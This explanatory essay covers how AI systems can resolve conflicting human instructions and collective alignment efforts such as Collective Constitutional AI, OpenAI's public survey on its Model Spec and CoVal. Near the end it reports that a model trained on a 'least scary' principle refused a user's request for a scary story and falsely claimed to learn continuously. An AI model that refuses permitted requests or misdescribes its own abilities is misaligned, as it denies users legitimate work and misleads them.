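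## Whose instruction counts when teachers disagree

Elena tells the family's robot, "Vacuum the living room after dinner." An hour later her daughter Ruth, who does her homework there, tells it, "Don't vacuum the living room after dinner." Both know what they want and mean what they say, so defences against bad teaching don't help the robot choose between them.

The robot could follow any of four simple policies. The table assumes that Elena runs the house and that her husband Paul, when the robot asks him, agrees with her.

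| Policy | What the robot does | What the policy assumes a norm is |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the latest speaker | Doesn't vacuum | A command that lasts until somebody gives a newer one |
| Obey the majority | Vacuums | What most members of the group want |
| Obey the person affected | Doesn't vacuum while Ruth is working | A protection for whoever would bear the cost |
| Obey the person in charge | Vacuums | A rule that gets its force from the position of whoever made it |

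Obeying the latest speaker works well when a single teacher changes her mind. When two people disagree, it rewards persistence, because Elena can win by repeating her instruction after Ruth has gone to bed. Obeying the person affected seems fair to Ruth, but Elena is affected too if dust sets off her asthma. Obeying the person in charge settles every dispute, but it means following that person's unreasonable instructions as well.

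OpenAI combines two of these policies in its Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. According to thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the platform's rules come before the developer's, and the developer's before the user's. Within a level, explicit instructions outrank implicit ones, and then later ones outrank earlier ones. If Elena and Ruth both count as users, Ruth's instruction wins because she spoke last. That makes more sense for a chatbot with one user at a time than for a robot that a family shares.

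Counting votes can fail to give an answer. Suppose the family considers vacuuming after dinner, before school or on Saturdays. Elena ranks them in that order. Paul's order is before school, Saturdays, after dinner, and Ruth's is Saturdays, after dinner, before school. Two of the three then prefer after dinner to before school, two prefer before school to Saturdays, and two prefer Saturdays to after dinner. Whichever time the robot picks, a majority would prefer another. Such problems belong to social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that AI developers should use this theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers.

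All four policies also assume that the robot must choose one person's instruction over another's. If a norm is a shared expectation, this family doesn't have one yet, and the robot could say so. In the household simulation that Kim and colleagues built, a robot facing a conflict of interests has to name the people affected or the rule, then propose a compromise, an order of turns or a refusal. It fails the test if it just carries out one side's request. *COMMET*, a 2025 system for household robots, relies more on advance guidance from users, who mark which solution they prefer for conflicts such as being told to put an apple in the sink while somebody is washing their hands there. But if Elena does the marking, her preferences also determine how the robot handles Ruth's conflicts.

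A developer with millions of users cannot talk things over with them all, as a robot can with three people, so it needs some way of combining what they say.

### A constitution from the American public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a language model on principles that the public had proposed and voted on. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. Their survey company could not supply some other categories, such as race.

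The researchers invited only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, because a pilot without this filter had attracted more spam. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many of those people had presumably never discussed it with friends or family, so the filter was stricter than that figure suggests.

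Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. They had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. Pilot participants who saw no examples were often confused, so the researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

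To choose among the statements, the researchers did not simply average the votes. Software sorted participants by how they had voted and found two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to more than 1,002, which Huang and colleagues don't explain.) Each statement $s$ then got a score for "group-aware consensus":

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The formula scores a statement by multiplying together the probabilities that a random member of each group $g$ agrees with it. Suppose 99% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 89% of all participants then agree, but the score is 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.69. A statement that 86% of each group agrees with is less popular overall but scores 0.74. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution.

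This protects a minority only if it is large and distinctive enough for the software to give it its own group. If 40 members of the smaller group all rejected a statement that everybody else accepted, the statement would still score about 0.90. The researchers set the cut-off to match the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, not according to how much consensus a principle needs. They counted 95 ideas there and kept the top public statements until they also had 95, partly to make sure the training would work.

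### How the two constitutions and models differed

The public constitution has 75 principles and Anthropic's has 58. About half of the ideas overlap. Anthropic drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whereas the public's principles appear to be mostly original. They put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and they more often describe what a model should do than what it should avoid.

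Anthropic's text includes four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer societies. The public text has none specifically about this, although one of the starting statements called for respect for non-Western perspectives. Americans are understandably less likely to think of what offends people elsewhere.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public constitution and the other Anthropic's. The models scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and mathematics. On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a particularly large difference on disability. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness, but they rated Anthropic's model as less harmful by 22 Elo points, which is equivalent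 to winning about 53% of comparisons. That margin was barely statistically significant.

The public model's answers to opinion polls were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People had asked for an impartial model, and an impartial model doesn't answer polls the way they would. Similarity to public opinion is therefore a poor measure of whether a model follows the public's norms.

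It is less clear how closely the model followed the constitution. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model said it had no view. This fits the public's preference for facts, but the researchers had written their prompts to bring out differences between the constitutions. They did not directly measure whether the model followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that the question remained open. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, such as the public constitution's requirements that answers be courteous "in every scenario" and that they be "without filter".

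### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged answers instead of proposing rules. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and ranked four answers to each. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to represent different opinions and the fourth with GPT-4o. Participants also explained their rankings and wrote their own criteria for a good answer.

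OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time, with high agreement on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed with it most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Developers had already trained the ranker on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Model Spec.

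OpenAI tried two ways of using the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec. In one, a model proposed changes automatically, and in the other, a researcher proposed them after reading the responses. Only the researcher noticed that participants would want models to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals.

According to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, one change OpenAI adopted was a clearer rule on political content. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or demographic group. The new wording allows content for a broad audience on the same condition, and adds that this applies to any politician, party or topic. Many participants also wanted to allow political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because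 of the risk of mass manipulation. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its own intentions but put it off until it had better safeguards.

Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had indefinitely shelved its planned "adult mode" after staff and investors objected. The mode still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). These objections evidently influenced OpenAI more than public support did.

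In January 2026, OpenAI published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 986 prompts with about 15,000 criteria that the same participants had rated from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). Participants wrote some of the criteria, and OpenAI wrote the others in advance. One version keeps all usable criteria, including those that conflict. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt.

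Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. When the criteria favoured one answer over another, an individual participant agreed a little over 60% of the time. The criteria matched the average of everyone's rankings about 75% of the time. This gap is to be expected when participants disagree with each other.

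### Asking for the values behind a rule

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman propose collecting the values behind people's views instead of asking for rules or rankings. They distinguish these values from preferences, goals and norms. Each value goes on a "values card", and the cards are linked in a "moral graph". A link from one card to another means that people consider the second value wiser than the first in a particular context.

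In Elena's family, Ruth's card might describe giving people quiet when they need to concentrate, and Elena's might describe keeping shared rooms pleasant for everyone. The family might agree that Ruth's value is wiser the evening before an exam and Elena's the evening before guests arrive. Their values are compatible even though their rules contradict each other, so a robot that understood both values could vacuum the hall until Ruth had finished.

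Recording the context means that neither value has to take priority in every situation. People's judgments still have to be combined, because people can also disagree about which value is wiser. A majority may well think its own values are the wise ones, and with three or more values the comparisons can form a cycle, as they did with the vacuuming times. Somebody also has to decide what the chosen value requires in practice. If the value is "Give people quiet when they need it", the robot still has to decide whether Ruth needs quiet while she is texting.

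Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman have a wider reason for wanting something like this. They argue that powerful AI systems that only do what their operators intend will wage wars and produce addictive content when told to, instead of looking for outcomes that suit everyone. This objection to always obeying the person in charge applies less to vacuum cleaners than to systems whose operators can seriously harm other people.

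### Minorities, separate models and the developer's veto

Averaging people's judgments, as Delphi's training did, tends to erase minority views. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* similarly criticises the process behind the public constitution as a kind of majority rule, although it also describes the results as a step towards more democratic AI. Huang and colleagues chose their consensus score to avoid this problem. The score stops a large group from imposing a principle on a smaller one, but it does so by leaving out the disputed principle, so the minority does not get its own norm either. Statements favouring the common good over individual rights, and individual liberty over collective welfare, both failed for lack of agreement across the groups, yet the model still has to respond when a user asks about a vaccine mandate.

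Asking how much people care can help a minority. Suppose 60 people slightly favour letting a model joke about a certain religion and rate this at 1, while 40 strongly object and rate it at −10. A vote allows the jokes by 60 to 40, but the average rating is −3.4, which rules them out. But people can exaggerate. If the 60 all answer 10 instead, the average rises to 2 and the jokes are allowed. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes proofs that some alignment methods violate desirable properties of this kind under certain conditions, so developers have to decide which failures they can accept.

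Minorities may also stay invisible when researchers ask people to rank answers that are all alike, because such rankings reveal little about people's values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* argues that current models produce such answers, and proposes generating answers that deliberately differ from each other. Its dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons gathered this way and is one of the collections that Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked for sycophancy.

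Each group could instead teach its own model, and OpenAI mentions the possibility of several defaults that reflect different values. This works well for conventions, since two care homes can have different television rules without harming anyone. But every group has minorities of its own. If most residents want to keep Frank out of the common room, a robot taught only by that group will help them do it, and Frank will be worse off than with a model taught by the whole country. The usual answer is to let groups decide conventions within fixed limits, which the developer mostly sets at present.

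That gives the developer a veto. OpenAI defends it by arguing that participants judged one answer at a time, without considering effects on society. One political message written for one voter looks harmless, but a million of them could be a manipulation campaign. Participants who supported erotica had also not weighed children's safety or emotional dependence. These are good reasons not to treat the results as binding.

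They are weaker reasons for leaving the final decision to OpenAI. The company chose the prompts, interpreted the rankings and judged the proposals, and it says that changes to its highest-level rules are the least likely to pass. LLMBase, a news site, observes that organisations more readily adopt public input that fits their existing values. OpenAI could have told participants about the risk of manipulation and asked them again. It acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with them and that people need more time to deliberate. Until developers do this, such surveys are consultations, and a participant who loses can't tell whether other people outvoted her or the company overruled her.

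### How much of the public's wording survived

No statement entered training exactly as somebody had written it, although participants in the American exercise had read that their rules would "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse, irrelevant suggestions and statements too badly phrased to understand, which left 275 of the 1,127 contributions. The roughly three quarters they removed were not necessarily all unusable, since some were duplicates.

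The researchers then merged similar statements. They list about 70 statements that they combined into 34, which suggests that roughly 40 of the 75 final principles each came from a single statement. Finally, they reworded everything to fit the template "Choose the response that …". The table gives examples from both the American exercise and *CoVal*.

| What a participant wrote | What happened to it |
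|---|---|
| "AI should be respectful" | Became "Choose the response that is most respectful" |
| "Never sexually harass" | Became a principle about what users are likely to view as harassment |
| "AI should be easily understandable" | Merged with a request for clear and concise answers |
| "The AI should report illegal activity" | Removed, because the chatbot had no means of reporting anything |
| "be neutral and take a position on one side" | Removed from *CoVal* as contradictory |
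| "Point out patriarchal power dynamics" | Absent from the short list, which asks only for a mention of gender equality |

Merging similar principles kept Anthropic's model from being given ten versions of "be unbiased", but it also hid the fact that many people had suggested the same idea. The researchers gave all the principles equal weight, so "most convenient" counted as much as "least harmful".

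The template did more damage than the merging in at least two cases. One principle reads "Choose the response that is least scary", and the public model refused to tell a scary story when a user asked for one. Whoever proposed it may only have wanted an AI that didn't frighten people. The template also turned a wish about how AI should develop into a principle favouring answers that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model said that it was "designed to continuously learn and improve" and that it became smarter as it saw more data. The other model said that it could not learn from new information.

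In *CoVal*, a language model did much of the merging of participants' requests into a short list, with human review. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context and another wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short list doesn't mention religion. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short list often reflects the dominant views among participants, and they also published the full list so others can see what is missing.

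People wrote more specific criteria when they had an answer in front of them. General rules proposed for a chatbot included "be kind" and "be fair", which nearly everyone accepts but which settle very little. After reading answers about universal basic income, participants asked for data from real trials, arguments on both sides, and no hint that poor people are lazy. A developer can check an answer against these requests without much rewriting. But each request covers a single question, so a developer who wants a general rule must still infer it and ask the participants whether it is what they meant.
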